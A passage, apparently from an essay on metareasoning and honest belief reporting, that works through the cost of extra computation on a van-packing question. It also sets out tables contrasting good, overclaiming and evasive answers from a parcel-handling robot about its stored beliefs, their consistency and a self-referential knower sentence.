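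*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that the obvious remedy, looking further ahead, worked badly in experiments because errors accumulated in the predictions about several rounds of thinking. A simpler option is for the designer to treat two case splits as a single step and compare their combined gain with the total computation they require.

There is also a limit to how much computation is worth paying for. Removing all error would save 10 euros on the van question, so at 2 euros a round, averaging more than five rounds would cost more than it could save. Hay and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for the expected number of computations under the best policy. A particular run can still exceed the limit if the results keep cancelling each other out and leave the decision as open as at the start.

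### Deciding whether to search

Working out whether another round is worthwhile is also a computation that takes time, so one can ask whether that computation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Loui (2013) calls this Hamlet's problem in *Defeasible Decisions*.

The cost of deciding whether to continue the van search can cancel the benefit of searching. Suppose each decision costs 1 euro. The program makes three of them (continue, continue, stop), so the total rises from 6.50 to 9.50 euros, hardly better than the 10 euros for answering at once. At 1.50 euros per decision, the total is 11 euros, which is worse than answering at once.

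Finding the best way to spend computing time can be harder than answering the original question. Conitzer and Sandholm show that dividing time among several problems is NP-complete, even for a company that can predict exactly what each hour will save. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none in many settings, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution.

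Designers usually solve this by fixing in advance a rule that takes little computation. Loui accepts that the highest level of deliberation will be less than optimal and leaves the comparison of good and bad strategies to off-line work. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian have the designer look for the best program the machine can run, given all the situations it is likely to meet, rather than the best computations for each decision.

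For the van question, the designer could measure error rates on a few thousand old loads and then write the 4 per cent threshold into the program. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation. The rule "always search for two rounds" takes even less and works equally well here, but someone has to revise it when the price of vans changes.

I would keep this rule in ordinary code, even if a language model does the searching. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models dividing a shared token budget among tasks respond only weakly to how many points each task is worth.

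### Five questions about parcels and vans

The robot now holds its four sentences about parcels and the probabilities for its three possible situations. It keeps Peano arithmetic in a separate part of the store, so that questions about parcels never depend on it. The program takes every snapshot at 10:00. For each question, the table gives a good answer, one that claims too much, and one that avoids the question.

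| Question | Good answer | Overclaiming | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you believe that parcel 8 is on shelf A? | Yes. That was one of my stored records at 10:00. | Yes, it is definitely there. | I am a program, so I have no real beliefs. |
| Do you believe that parcel 8 is fragile? | Yes. I have no record that says so, but at 10:00 it followed from two others: parcel 8 is on shelf A, and everything on shelf A is fragile. | Yes, so I will lift it gently. | I have no record of that. |
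| Do you know where parcel 7 is? | No. My records at 10:00 put it on shelf A or shelf B but do not settle which. Shelf A is more likely. | It is on shelf A. | I have no definite information about parcel 7. |
| How sure are you that parcel 7 is on shelf A? | My probability at 10:00 was exactly 80 per cent. | 80 per cent, and you can rely on that figure. | It might be there. |
| Do your measurements show that tonight's load fits into one van? | I have not found a way to fit it in, using the 10:00 measurements and two extra rounds of searching. After that much searching, my answers are wrong about one time in 40. | No, it does not fit. | Packing problems are very hard. |

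Finding parcel 8's location takes one lookup. If the night worker has moved the parcel, the overclaiming answer is false, but the good answer is still true because it describes the store at 10:00.

The evasive answer about fragility is literally true, since Fragile(8) is not in the store, but the worker probably wants to know how to handle the parcel, not what the store contains. The overclaiming answer wrongly treats a belief the program can derive as one it acts on, when the gripper still takes its force from the table of weights. If a worker asks, "Will you treat parcel 8 as fragile?", the program should look for test results and, if there are none, reply, "I cannot tell from my records, because nobody has tested whether they affect my grip."

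For parcel 7, the program finds a counterexample for each shelf, so its "no" is exact and more searching by the program would not improve it. The worker can learn more by looking at the shelves, and the good answer gives the two places to look.

The program can say "exactly" because it reads the probability from outside. Under the probabilistic reflection principle, the robot itself would be certain only that the probability lies within certain intervals. If workers have checked such estimates against the parcels' actual locations, the program can also report how accurate the estimates were.

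Of the five questions, the spending rule matters only for the one about the van. Two rounds bring the error down to 2.5 per cent, or one in 40. The answer "No, it does not fit" omits this error rate, so a manager who would lose far more than 100 euros by hiring a second van could not tell that a third round might be worth paying for.

### Three questions about the beliefs themselves

| Question | Good answer | Overclaiming | Evasive |
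|---|---|---|---|
| Are any of your beliefs false? | I cannot tell from my records. In the last stock check, 3 of 200 similar records were wrong. At that rate, there is about a 6 per cent chance that at least one of my four parcel records at 10:00 was wrong. | No. I have checked every one of them. | Anyone can make mistakes. |
| Are your beliefs consistent? | My parcel records at 10:00 were, because I found an arrangement of the parcels that makes them all true. I cannot prove from my beliefs about arithmetic that those are consistent, but mathematicians have proved it using stronger assumptions. | Yes, I have proved it. | No system can know that about itself. |
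| Do you believe the sentence "The robot does not believe this sentence"? | I cannot answer yes or no. The sentence is about whether I believe it, and my rules for reasoning about my beliefs do not cover such sentences. It was not among my stored records at 10:00. | No, I do not. | I do not understand the question. |

The question about false beliefs, taken literally, includes any belief the robot forms about the answer. The program avoids this by limiting the question to the four parcel records in the 10:00 snapshot. It must not answer by querying the store, because each of the four records follows from the store. The robot would be checking each record against itself, and would report that none was false even if the night worker had moved every parcel.

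Evidence about errors has to come from the shelves, through the stock check. If 1.5 per cent of such records are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.985⁴, or about 94 per cent. With 400 records, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.8 per cent. The program has to keep these figures out of the store, because a coherent robot gives probability 1 to each of its stored sentences and so cannot also give 6 per cent to the possibility that at least one of the four is false.

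The program answers the consistency question differently for the two parts of the store. It can show that the parcel records are consistent by describing any of the three situations that fit them, so it would be false to say that no system can know this about its own records. For arithmetic, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a consistency proof from the robot's own beliefs if those beliefs are consistent, so the program cites Gentzen's proof instead.

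The last question is a knower sentence, and step 2 detects it before any search begins. Answering "no" would assert the sentence that the robot says it does not believe. The remark about stored records is harmless because it concerns a different sense of "believe" and a particular time, and anyone can check it against the saved copy. The program should keep the rest of its explanation out of the store.
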